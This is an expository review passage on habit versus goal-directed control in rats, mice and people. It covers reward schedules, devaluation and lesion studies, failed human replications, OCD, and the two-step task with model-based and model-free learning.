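| Presses per minute | Ratio schedule (1 in 20) | Interval schedule (1 minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

On the interval schedule, the average time between pellets is one minute plus the wait for the next press, which is 6 seconds at 10 presses a minute. If the rat goes from 10 to 20 presses a minute, it gets twice as many pellets on the ratio schedule but only about 5% more on the interval schedule.

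In *A theory of actions and habits*, Omar Pérez and Dickinson base their account on this difference. As in Dickinson's earlier account, goal-directed control depends on the correlation between responding and reward. Habit strength comes from the prediction errors that occur when a reward closely follows a response, and the two strengths are added together. On an interval schedule, the rat experiences only a weak correlation between pressing and reward, so habit accounts for more of its pressing. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, explain how the same idea applies to overtraining. A practised rat presses at a steady rate, and if that rate hardly varies, the rat can't detect that pressing more brings more food.

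The 2005 theory has trouble explaining the effect of schedules. Interval schedules tend to produce habits more readily than ratio schedules, even when experimenters match the probability that a press is rewarded. With that probability matched, a learner that stores one value for each press would learn the same value on both schedules, and a world model that records only what follows each press would also be the same. The simulated rat has no rate of pressing, so it cannot detect the difference between schedules that seems to matter to real rats. A learner that also tracked time, which the 2005 theory does not include, might detect it.

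### Giving the food away

To test whether an animal knows what its action achieves, experimenters can also deliver food without the action, a procedure called contingency degradation. The contingency is the difference between two probabilities:

P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose a press brings a pellet with probability 0.05 in any second, and no pellets come otherwise, so the contingency is 0.05. If the experimenter also delivers pellets with probability 0.05 in the seconds without a press, the contingency drops to 0 and the rat gains nothing by pressing. If the probability of free pellets rises further, the contingency becomes negative and pressing reduces the amount of food the rat gets. A goal-directed rat should slow down in both cases.

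A model-free learner can also adapt, because food keeps arriving under the new rule and the learner can gradually discover that other behavior earns as much food as pressing. The two learners therefore differ only in how quickly they adapt, unless the experimenter uses two actions and two foods and delivers only one of the foods for free. A free pellet rewards whatever the rat happens to be doing when it arrives, so cached values give the rat little reason to abandon the action that earns pellets rather than the other action.

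In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test. Their mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink with their heads held still. At first, every press earned a drink. The mice then spent one day on an interval schedule averaging 15 seconds, followed by either two or seven days on one averaging 30 seconds. Before each devaluation test, the mice drank freely for 45 minutes, once with the flavour they had worked for and once with the other flavour. Mice that had two days on the 30-second schedule pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other. Mice that had seven days showed no reliable difference.

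Next, the drink came automatically every 20 seconds, but any press restarted the wait. The briefly trained mice cut back on pressing, while the overtrained mice pressed more and so received fewer drinks. The overtrained mice also pressed more the next day, when no drinks came at all. A quickly changing cached value would produce less persistence than this, since these mice had spent an hour making presses that only delayed their drink. The value would have to change very little with each press, which is possible because many presses go unrewarded on an interval schedule even during ordinary training.

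### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

Behavioural experiments alone cannot rule out a single learning system that changes with practice. Researchers have therefore tested whether damage to one part of the brain removes goal-directed control while damage to another removes habit. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is stronger evidence for separate systems than the effect of one lesion, because that lesion might make every difficult task harder.

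Drummond and Niv illustrate the brain basis of goal-directed action with an experiment that researchers at Cardiff University published in 2003. Before training, the researchers damaged either the prelimbic cortex or the infralimbic cortex just below it, both on the inner surface of the rats' frontal lobes. Other rats had surgery without the damage. Each rat then learned to press one lever for pellets and another, in a different chamber, for sugar solution. By the end of training, it had earned about 500 rewards from one lever and 50 from the other. For the test, it had as much as it wanted of one food and then had access to each lever in turn, but pressing earned nothing.

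| Rats | Lever with 50 rewards | Lever with 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No damage (10 rats) | Pressed less for the devalued food | No reliable difference |
| Prelimbic damage (10 rats) | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Infralimbic damage (7 rats) | Pressed less for the devalued food | Pressed less for the devalued food |

Rats with prelimbic damage learned to press as quickly as the others, so habit learning seems able to support pressing from early on. More surprisingly, rats with infralimbic damage still acted on the value of the food after 500 rewards, which suggests that long practice normally lets something else override knowledge of the outcome rather than erasing it. This fits the idea that two learners work in parallel, but the researchers doubted that the infralimbic cortex stores habits. They thought it more likely suppresses goal-directed control once a habit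 is available, which would give it a role in arbitration.

The test of whether damage changed how training affected sensitivity to devaluation only just reached the usual threshold for significance. The levers also differed in reward schedule as well as amount of practice, so the schedule may have contributed to the habit. Rats spent 15 sessions on an interval schedule with the heavily trained lever before moving to a ratio schedule. They worked the other lever only on ratio schedules, after surgery and initial tray training.

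The rats' visits to the food tray complicate the 2005 theory. Devaluation reduced these visits in every group, after both amounts of training. Daw and colleagues attribute such results to the tray's closeness to the food. But prelimbic damage made lever pressing insensitive to devaluation while tray visits remained sensitive to it, so the visits probably depend on something other than the planning that guides lever presses. A rat may be drawn to a place where it expects food it likes.

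An experiment by Balleine and colleagues, described by Drummond and Niv, gives better evidence that distance matters. Hungry rats learned two arbitrary actions to get food, pressing a lever and then pulling a chain. When the rats were full and the actions no longer produced food, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. A rat can evidently be habitual at one step of a sequence and goal-directed at the next, as the uncertainty rule predicts.

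Later lesion studies have complicated the account of the prefrontal cortex's role. Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009), in *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*, concluded that the prelimbic cortex contributes to goal-directed behaviour only temporarily. Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, found that rats with medial prefrontal lesions could still adapt when the contingency changed. An animal can therefore lose sensitivity to an outcome's value but remain sensitive to what its action achieves, although Dickinson's definition of goal-directed behaviour requires sensitivity to both.

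### Damage to the striatum

The striatum is a large structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) studied the striatum's upper outer part, the dorsolateral striatum. They trained rats with and without damage to this area to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules. They then made some of the rats ill after eating sucrose, and these rats ate less of it whether or not they had brain damage. In a later lever test without sucrose, the undamaged rats pressed regardless of the devaluation, while the rats with dorsolateral damage pressed less if they had come to dislike sucrose.

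A second experiment added rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, which lies closer to the middle of the brain. These rats kept pressing like the undamaged rats, so damage to the upper striatum does not always restore sensitivity. But the experiment could not show whether dorsomedial damage removes goal-directed control, because the undamaged rats were already insensitive after this training.

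The other half of the dissociation comes from experiments with training that normally leaves rats goal-directed. *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats* summarizes work in which damage to the dorsomedial striatum and the cortical areas connected to it impaired learning about actions and their outcomes, and made actions habitual after less training. *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* reports that inflammation in the dorsomedial striatum instead made rats more goal-directed, apparently by affecting cells that support neurons.

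When a brain region is damaged before rats start training, experimenters can't tell whether the rats need it to form a habit or to use one. To separate the two, Manusky and colleagues left the dorsolateral striatum working while mice trained and quieted it before each test. They used a virus to give neurons there an artificial receptor, then injected a drug that quieted neurons with that receptor. Control mice got the drug but not the receptor. With the region quieted, mice that had trained for seven days pressed less for the devalued flavour and cut back when pressing delayed the drink, whereas overtrained control mice did neither.

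These mice had evidently kept their knowledge of the outcome throughout overtraining, and the dorsolateral striatum was necessary for the habit to prevail. The evidence was stronger for the delayed drinks (p = 0.001 for the combined effect of training and inhibition on pressing) than for devaluation (p = 0.048 on the main index of sensitivity). Neither result shows what the region stores, because inhibiting it would have the same effect if it held a direct link from the lever to pressing, with no value attached. Recordings of dopamine neurons, which seem to signal reward prediction errors, give more direct evidence on that question.

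### Overtrained rats that stay goal-directed

Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kosaki and Dickinson trained rats extensively on an interval schedule with two levers, each earning a different food. These rats stayed goal-directed. Other rats, which had one lever for one food and received the second food free, formed a habit. Both groups received two foods, so variety of food alone cannot explain the difference.

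Hu and colleagues asked whether rats need to choose between two levers to stay goal-directed. Over 15 training sessions, their rats had access to only one lever at a time, in alternation. The levers delivered food on interval schedules averaging either 15 or 90 seconds. In the first two experiments, the levers delivered different foods, and the researchers gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods. In the third, both levers delivered pellets, and the researchers compared rats with and without an aversion to pellets.

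| Experiment | Average interval | Total rewards earned | Less pressing for the devalued food? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 seconds | 1,400 | No reliable difference |
| 1 | 90 seconds | 470 | Yes |
| 2 | 15 seconds | 470 | Yes |
| 2 | 90 seconds | 1,400 | Yes |
| 3 | 15 seconds on one lever, 90 on the other | 935 | Yes, on both levers |

Only the rats that earned 1,400 rewards at the faster rate seemed to form habits, and the evidence that they did is weak. The first experiment had 12 rats in each group, and the effect of devaluation did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.09). The rats that stayed goal-directed after 1,400 rewards had earned roughly 700 from each lever, well over the 500 that were enough to produce habits in Adams's experiment with a single lever.

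The third experiment also bears on a disagreement about arbitration. When two actions earn the same food, Dickinson's account predicts a habit after overtraining, while Keramati and colleagues' rule predicts goal-directed control. Hu and colleagues' rats stayed goal-directed, but they never had both levers available at once, so the prediction about free choice remained untested. In an earlier experiment that Hu and colleagues discuss, both actions earned the same food on the same schedule, and a habit developed. Hu and colleagues suggest that the different schedules in their own experiment helped the rats keep track of what each lever did.

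Some rats stay goal-directed even with a single action. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) tested whether goal-directed control grows with training, contrary to the usual view, and found that it survived overtraining. Hu and colleagues describe another experiment in which rats on a 15-second interval schedule were sensitive to devaluation after moderate training, while rats on a 45-second schedule became sensitive only after much more training.

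That last change is the opposite of the one that Daw and colleagues and Keramati and colleagues set out to explain. A model-based learner could show this change if food came so rarely that the learner took a long time to discover that pressing produced food. Until then, its world model would not link pressing to food, so devaluing the food would not reduce its pressing. If so, the early pressing on the 45-second schedule would have looked like a habit because the rats had not yet learned this link.

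Cues and attention also affect whether behaviour is habitual. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* identifies the lever sliding into the chamber as one such cue. Hu and colleagues suggest that when a cue reliably announces that food is available, the animal can pay less attention to its own response, and they cite experiments in which making such cues less predictable restored goal-directed control. In *Sustaining temporal attention*, keeping rats attentive to the timing of events prevented them from showing habits. The number of rewards an animal has earned therefore does not reliably indicate whether its behaviour is habitual.

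### What continued pressing can mean

Experimenters infer a habit when devaluation does not change an animal's behavior, but a small experiment can miss a real change. In *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism*, from 2026, twenty ordinary mice did not press significantly less after devaluation (p = 0.17), which the paper treats as consistent with habit. Fifteen BTBR mice did press significantly less (p = 0.032), and the paper concludes that this strain has trouble forming habits. But a p-value of 0.17 is not evidence that the ordinary mice ignored the value of the food, because it is compatible with a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to detect. The BTBR males alone also showed no significant reduction (p = 0.25). Establishing that the strains differ would require comparing the sizes of their reductions directly.

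Incomplete devaluation causes the same problem, and *The evaluation of devaluation* argues that it has made goal-directed people look habitual. Animal experimenters check for it by testing whether the animals still eat the food, or still press for it when pressing delivers it again. In Hu and colleagues' first experiment, even the apparently habitual rats pressed less for the devalued food once they could earn it again. A failed devaluation is therefore unlikely, but the small sample is still a concern.

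Even when an animal really is insensitive to devaluation, this does not show that it relies on cached values. Thorndike's bond between situation and response would also produce the insensitivity, as would planning too few steps ahead. *Hierarchical Action Control* argues for another possibility, that goal-directed and habitual control cooperate. An animal might choose a whole sequence of actions for its outcome and then carry it out without reconsidering each step.

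Insensitivity to devaluation can also appear without a trained action like a lever press. *Habits in Pavlovian learning* describes experiments in which González and colleagues gave rats a neutral flavour mixed with sugar. After brief exposure, rats sated with sugar lost their preference for the flavour, but after long exposure they kept it. A cached value attached to the flavour could explain this, but so could a lasting change in how much the rats liked the taste.

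Because of such ambiguities, *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* recommends limiting conclusions to what an experiment actually changed. Researchers would then report insensitivity to an outcome's value without assuming that the whole behaviour is habitual. Hu and colleagues' third experiment shows why this is sensible. Rats with an aversion to pellets kept up more of their usual pressing on the 15-second lever than on the 90-second lever, which makes pressing the 15-second lever look more habitual. But the difference in pressing between these rats and rats that still liked pellets was also larger on the 15-second lever, which makes pressing it look more goal-directed. Hu and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards strengthen both kinds of control. This fits more easily with Pérez and Dickinson's theory, in which the two strengths add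 up, than with the 2005 rule, under which each action's value comes from one learner or the other.

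## Attempts to produce habits in people in the laboratory

Long practice can make rats insensitive to devaluation, and researchers have tried since the 2000s to produce the same change in people. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, adapted the lever experiment for 32 hungry volunteers in a brain scanner. When one abstract picture appeared, pressing a certain button could earn M&Ms, and when another appeared, a different button could earn corn chips. The volunteers pressed as often as they liked. Rewards came on an interval schedule averaging ten seconds, a kind that tends to produce habits in rats.

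Half of the volunteers trained for two eight-minute sessions on one day, and the other half for twelve sessions over three days. They then ate one of the foods until it was no longer pleasant and went back into the scanner for a three-minute test without rewards. The one-day group reduced its pressing more for the food it had eaten than for the other food. The three-day group pressed about equally for both. The difference between the groups was statistically significant with or without one outlier in the three-day group.

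This was little training by the standards of the rat experiments. Volunteers worked for a little over five minutes per session, so they could each earn roughly 60 rewards in one day or 380 in three, divided between two foods. Adams's rats needed between 100 and 500 rewards from a single lever to form a habit, and rats that work for two foods tend to stay goal-directed for longer. The animal evidence therefore gave no strong reason to expect a habit after three days.

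### Five failures

Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by extending training (*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, 2018). The last column of the table gives the p-value for the crucial test of whether the amount of training changed the effect of devaluation.

| What people worked for | Participants | Training compared | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
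| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | 0.19 |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | 0.062 |
| Coins worth points | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | 0.21 |
| M&Ms and corn chips | 64 | 1 or 3 days | Above 0.3 |
| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | 1 or 3 days | Above 0.3 |

In the first experiment, a white square on the left or right of a screen warned of a shock to that wrist, and pressing a foot pedal cancelled it. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to the warning for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist, and people with more practice were about as quick to stop as people with less. The second experiment, which replaced the shocks with noises in one ear, came closest to showing an effect of practice. But the result is hard to explain as habit formation, because people with 48 trials per cue differed from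 people with 4, while people with 96 did not differ from people with 4.

In the coin experiment, each participant practised some pictures for one day and others for three. The researchers then announced a stock market crash that made some coins subtract points, and showed each picture for only a second. Participants made about as many mistakes with the pictures they had practised for three days as with those they had practised for one.

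The two food experiments repeated Tricomi and colleagues' procedure in New York and Amsterdam. Participants pressed less for the food they had eaten, and the reduction was similar after one day of training and after three, although in New York the three-day group had made about 8,600 presses on average and the one-day group about 1,900. In each experiment, the data were almost four times as probable if the amount of training made no difference to the effect of devaluation as if it did. A sample of 16 people would have given an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one originally reported, so these samples should have been ample. But small studies often overestimate effects, and these experiments could have missed a weaker one.

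De Wit and colleagues also found that their instructions differed from those in the original experiment. Their participants read every day that they didn't have to keep pressing if they wanted no more of a food, while the original participants read this only on the first day. In the original experiment, the one-day group had therefore read it shortly before the test and the three-day group two days earlier, so forgetting the instruction could have produced the difference that looked like habit. The researchers suspected that the change in instructions was minor, but the original design doesn't rule out this explanation.

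Another avoidance study, *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress*, likewise found no increase in habitual responding after five times as much training, or when people trained while distracted. All training took place in a single session, so the study did not test whether habits require practice over several days.

### Can a habit form in a day?

Four laboratories, including members of the original team, then ran the food experiment together, using a preregistered analysis plan. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*, analysed five data sets from Pasadena, Hamburg, Sydney and Tel Aviv, with 306 participants in total. Devaluation reduced pressing in all five, and the amount of training did not reliably change the reduction in any of them. In one of the Pasadena data sets, participants lay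 still on a mock scanner bed while a speaker played scanner noise, so those conditions were evidently not enough to reproduce the original effect.

Pool and colleagues then looked at individuals. They gave each person a score:

Score = (V_after − V_before) − (D_after − D_before)

V is the rate of pressing for the food that kept its value, and D is the rate for the devalued food. Each is measured before and after devaluation. Suppose someone presses twice a second for both foods during training. In the test, she still presses twice a second for the valued food but only once every two seconds for the devalued one. Her score is (2 − 2) − (0.5 − 2) = 1.5. She would have scored 0 if her pressing for both foods had stayed the same or fallen by the same amount.

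Next, the researchers fitted models that treat the scores as a mixture of overlapping groups. They chose the number of groups using a criterion that favours a close fit to the data but penalises each extra group. The best model had two groups, one of 212 people with scores around 0 and one of 94 people with clearly positive scores. The first group contained 68% of the people who had trained for one day and 71% of those who had trained for three.

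Pool and colleagues concluded that a minority of participants had produced the average effect of devaluation, and that most people might already have formed a habit after one day. If so, two more days of training would have changed little. This would explain the failed replications but not the original result, because Tricomi and colleagues' one-day group did respond to devaluation.

Pool and colleagues suggested stress as an explanation. Among 199 people who had completed questionnaires, those with less anxiety and worry seemed to form habits with training, while those with more were already insensitive after one day. Anxious people may be less willing to enter a scanner, so the original volunteers could have been unusually calm. Pool and colleagues presented this as an exploratory finding.

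In *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain*, Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023) repeated the procedure in a real scanner with 123 people, about four times the original sample. They had expected the scanner to restore the effect for several reasons, including that its noise might take up attention and that calm people might be more likely to volunteer. Three days of training again produced no more habit than one. Most people in both groups fell into the insensitive cluster, which Gera and colleagues also took as a sign of rapid habit formation.

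A score near 0 is weak evidence of habit, though. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, point out that people may score near 0 because they are confused, have not learned what each action earns, or are trying things out once rewards stop arriving. Pool and colleagues also raised the possibility that their participants had little reason to stop pressing, even if they were sick of M&Ms, because pressing a key takes almost no effort and they knew that nobody could make them eat what they earned.

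### Replacing food with money

In *The evaluation of devaluation* (July 2026), Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues reported a version of the experiment that removes this ambiguity. Students pressed keys to collect pictures of diamonds and gold bars, both of which added to their pay. After training, the experimenters told them that one of the two would now reduce their pay. Pressing for the devalued treasure therefore lost them money, and they had no good reason to collect it for later.

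The researchers tested 123 students and left out 16 who had not learned which picture went with which treasure. Of the 107 who remained, 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three. Devaluation greatly reduced pressing in both groups, with no reliable difference between them (p = 0.17).

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had predicted that all participants would form a single goal-directed cluster, but the best model again had two. This time the sensitive cluster was larger, with 71 people compared with 36. Even the "insensitive" people mostly pressed less for the devalued treasure, with an average reduction about as large as that of the sensitive people in the earlier replications. More surprisingly, the sensitive cluster included 77% of the students who had trained for three days and only 56% of those who had trained for one (p = 0.041). If habits had already reached their limit after a day,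 longer training should not have changed these proportions. The extra training may instead have helped students understand the task.

The cluster labels could also mislead. Some people who never pressed for the devalued treasure during the test ended up in the insensitive cluster, because they had hardly pressed during training either. Someone who goes from one press every ten seconds to none has stopped completely, but her score rises by only 0.1.

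To find out why some students kept pressing, the researchers compared the scores with ratings of how pleasant each treasure was after devaluation. Students who rated the two treasures more similarly changed their behaviour less (a correlation of 0.32). Some had apparently misunderstood the announcement and were pressing for a treasure they still thought was worth having. In the earlier food data, people whose liking for the devalued food had fallen less, relative to the other food, also changed their pressing less (a correlation of 0.20 in Pool and colleagues' data and 0.28 in Gera and colleagues' data). The drop in a person's hunger did not predict the change in pressing.

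These correlations support the explanation only weakly. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people, and one of 0.32 for about 10%. Ratings are a crude measure of what someone wants, so the true relationship may be stronger, but the ratings alone cannot show that most of the insensitive people in the food experiments were pursuing the food deliberately. The study also had no comparison group that worked for food. People who are told that a key press will lose them money have a strong reason to control themselves, and they might suppress a habit that would have appeared with M&Ms.

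A second 2026 study suggests that misunderstanding is not the whole explanation. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) trained people in a scanner to swipe for gold and silver coins, then devalued one kind of coin. Before the main test, they let participants choose freely between the coins and excluded the few who did not clearly prefer the valuable kind. Of the 108 healthy people in the main analysis, 53 still showed little or no preference for the swipe that earned the valuable coins.

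These 53 people evidently knew which coin was worth having, but may not have known which swipe earned it. People who could later say which swipe earned which coin were more likely to be goal-directed (p = 0.003), while knowing which swipe went with which picture made no reliable difference. A planner whose world model lacked the link between swipes and coins would also swipe for both coins. Johri and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, partly because activity during training in the posterior putamen, the human counterpart of the rat's dorsolateral striatum, predicted which group a person would fall into. These predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

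### Hurrying people

People have habits outside the laboratory. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema were more likely to eat it there even when it was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of their habit did not predict whether they ate it. The difficulty of demonstrating habits in the laboratory may therefore lie in the devaluation test, which gives people as much time as they like to notice what they are doing.

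In 2019, Hardwick and colleagues limited the time people had to think before responding, in an experiment that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe. People learned which of several responses to make to each of four symbols, either in one session or over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the symbols, so that the correct key for a symbol might change from the first to the third, for example. In the forced-response test that followed, they controlled how long people had between seeing a symbol and having to respond, and sometimes people had to press a key before they had time to think.

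People with four days of practice made the old response more often than people with one session, but only when they had little time to prepare. The people with more practice had therefore learned the new rule and could follow it, but the old response was ready sooner.

A habit can thus exist without appearing in behaviour. If Tricomi and colleagues' participants formed habits, a self-paced test would have given them plenty of opportunity to override those habits. The failures to replicate show that devaluation tests of this kind are poor at detecting effects of overtraining, not that overtraining has no effect. Martínez-López and colleagues found that even when people responded correctly to a changed rule, those with more practice took longer to do so. Luque and colleagues found that training increased a similar delay after devaluation, but only under time pressure. *Naturally disengaging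 control to reveal habits* also reports reliable effects of overtraining, including in a version of the task without the several steps that the researchers had expected to encourage habits (p = 0.020).

Time pressure alone does not seem to be enough to reveal an effect of training. De Wit and colleagues showed each picture for one second in their coin experiment, and for only 0.8 seconds in a further test after the popcorn experiment, but found no such effect in either. These intervals may still have been long enough for people to think. The tests also required people to withhold a response, whereas Hardwick and colleagues' test required them to make a different one. Du and Haith have proposed that choosing and preparing a response becomes habitual more easily than starting it. If so, a person in a devaluation test may prepare the old response but never start it.

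The forced-response results are easier to explain with Keramati and colleagues' theory of arbitration than with the 2005 theory. In Keramati and colleagues' theory, deliberation takes time, while the cached value is available at once. The 2005 theory compares the two learners only after both have finished, so it doesn't account for how long a person has to respond. It would need an extra assumption to explain the results, perhaps that an interrupted search leaves its estimate very uncertain.

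Hardwick and colleagues changed which response was correct but not the worth of the outcome, so their experiment did not test for devaluation. It also leaves open whether a cached value produces the old response, because a direct link from symbol to response would explain the errors just as well, and perhaps better. In the lever example, the cached value of pressing was already 0.99 by the tenth trial, so days of further practice would hardly have raised it, whereas a link that strengthens with every repetition would keep growing. However, a model-free learner with a much lower learning rate could also keep changing for days, so the effect of practice does not settle which explanation is correct.

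### Obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to repeat actions such as washing or checking, even though they often know that the actions achieve nothing. Graybiel and Rauch suggested in 2000 that OCD is a disorder of habit learning. According to *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, they based this on similarities between the brain regions involved in OCD and those that researchers then associated with habits.

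Gillan and colleagues tested the idea with devaluation, in experiments that de Wit and colleagues review. Patients and healthy people learned to press pedals to avoid shocks, much as in the first of the five failed experiments. When the experimenters disconnected one electrode after three trials with each warning, the two groups adjusted equally well. After another 30 trials with each warning, the patients pressed more often than the healthy people to avoid a shock that could no longer come. In a follow-up with 40 trials per warning, patients were again less sensitive to devaluation.

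This result could mean that the patients form habits unusually fast, or that they form ordinary habits but are less able to override them, because a devaluation test measures the balance between habit and goal-directed control. Two further findings favour the second explanation. In a test like the one with coins, patients' errors were related to how well they knew which response earned which outcome, but not to how well they knew which response went with which picture. And when Gillan and colleagues scanned patients during the avoidance task, insensitivity to devaluation was associated with excessive activity in the caudate, which researchers link to goal-directed control, while activity in the putamen did not differ between patients and healthy people.

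Weak goal-directed control does not fully explain the patients' behavior, because it should have made them do worse after three trials as well, so something must have built up during the next 30. De Wit and colleagues suggest that practice strengthened habits in both groups, and that healthy people could suppress theirs. Their avoidance experiments fit this account, since healthy people given up to 96 trials per warning mostly stopped responding when the threat was gone. However, they found no reliable effect of practice in those experiments, which makes the test a doubtful measure of habit strength, since practice is supposed to create habits.

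Johri and colleagues offer some support for the first reading. Across all 199 people in their study, those with higher scores for obsessive-compulsive symptoms were somewhat more likely to keep swiping for the devalued coin (p = 0.036). The pattern of putamen activity they had identified in healthy people also helped to distinguish habitual from goal-directed patients. But the 55 patients had various psychiatric diagnoses, so this is weak evidence about OCD in particular.

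A forced-response test could help separate the two readings. If patients form stronger habits, they should make more old responses than healthy people when both groups have to hurry. If their goal-directed control is weak, the groups could perform similarly when hurried, but patients would keep making the old response when given enough time for healthy people to correct it.

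## The two-step task in people

A devaluation test usually measures one change in each person's behaviour, after a period of training. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced what became known as the two-step task, in which the value of the outcomes keeps changing, so every choice gives some information about how the person learns. Much of the evidence that people use both model-free and model-based learning comes from this task.

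Each trial has two choices. The participant first picks one of two options, A or B, each marked with a Tibetan character that has no meaning in the task. A leads to state X 70% of the time and to state Y 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. The 70% moves are called common transitions and the 30% moves rare transitions. Each state offers its own two options, and the participant picks one and either wins money or gets nothing. Each of these four options has its own chance of paying, which drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning which options are best.

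Seventeen healthy adults each completed 201 trials in a brain scanner, after 50 practice trials with different pictures. The researchers told them that the transition probabilities would stay fixed and that each first-step option led mainly to one state, but not which state.

### One rare, rewarded trial

Suppose a participant currently estimates that X is worth 0.8 and Y is worth 0.2, where the value of a state is the value of its better option. (Estimates can stray outside the true range.) A model-based learner works out the first choice from these numbers:

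Q_MB(A) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

Q_MB(B) = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38

She chooses A, lands in Y through a rare transition, picks the better option there and wins. With a learning rate of 0.5, the win raises the value of Y from 0.2 to 0.6. The same calculation now gives 0.74 for A and 0.66 for B. Both values rise because either option can lead to Y, but B's rises more because B usually leads there. A's advantage shrinks from 0.24 to 0.08, so she is now more likely to switch to B.

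A model-free learner updates only the option it chose:

Q_MF(A) ← Q_MF(A) + α[λr + (1 − λ)Q(Y) − Q_MF(A)]

Here r is the reward and Q(Y) is the value, before the win, of the option she took in Y. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the update to A's value depends on the final reward and how much on Q(Y). With λ = 1, the update uses only the reward. If the model-free values of A and B also started at 0.62 and 0.38, A's value rises to 0.81 and B's stays the same. With λ = 0, A's value would fall to 0.41 whether or not she won, because the update would use only Q(Y), which is low given Y's poor record.

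Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the model-based and model-free values, w·Q_MB + (1 − w)·Q_MF. Held and colleagues later used the same mixture.

The table shows the values after the rare win and the chance of choosing A again under the 2005 theory's choice rule with β = 5. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) used these settings of α and β for the simulations in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* because the settings are close to the typical estimates for the original participants.

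| Learner | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 0.62 | 0.38 | 77% |
| Model-based | 0.74 | 0.66 | 60% |
| Model-free, λ = 1 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 90% |
| Mixture, w = 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 81% |

After a common transition, both learners respond in the same direction, so only the rare transitions separate them.

| Previous trial | Model-free learner (λ = 1) | Model-based learner |
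|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats more | Repeats more |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeats more | Repeats less |
| Common transition, no reward | Repeats less | Repeats less |
| Rare transition, no reward | Repeats less | Repeats more |

### A mixture in seventeen people

To test for these patterns without assuming a particular learning algorithm, researchers predict whether a person repeats the last first-stage choice:

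P(repeat) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(b₀ + b₁R + b₂T + b₃RT)])

R is +1 after a reward and −1 after no reward, and T is +1 after a common transition and −1 after a rare one. A model-free learner should show a positive b₁, which is an effect of reward regardless of transition. A model-based learner should show a positive b₃, an interaction in which the effect of reward depends on the transition.

Daw and colleagues found that reward made people more likely to repeat a choice (p < 0.00000001), and they also found the interaction (p < 0.00005). In the fitted mixture model, the median w was 0.39, and half of the participants fell between 0.29 and 0.59. The median λ was 0.57, so the model-free part of the model learned from both the final reward and the value of the intermediate state.

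The evidence for a mixture is stronger for the group than for individuals. Across all 17 participants together, the mixture fitted far better than either kind of learning alone. When each person was considered separately, it fitted significantly better than pure model-based learning for 14 people, but significantly better than pure model-free learning for only 5. The effect of reward and the interaction were both positive in only 7 people.

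Daw and colleagues saw the task as an extension of the devaluation test, since it repeatedly tests whether people adjust their first choice when the value of what it leads to has changed. The resemblance is only partial, because participants are not overtrained and no outcome becomes worthless. Rewards also keep arriving, so a model-free learner can always catch up. The fitted model-free values change very quickly, by about half of the prediction error after a single trial. This looks quite different from the behavior of the overtrained mice, which kept pressing a lever for an hour even though pressing delayed their drink.

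### Model-free learners that look like planners

Planning has almost no advantage over model-free learning in this task. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated a planner and a model-free learner, each with the settings that maximized its reward. Both were rewarded on about 56% of trials, compared with 50% for choosing at random. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simpler version in which common transitions happen 80% of the time and each second-step state has only one option. One of these states gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swap. In this version, the planner was rewarded on 65% of trials and the model-free learner on 59%.

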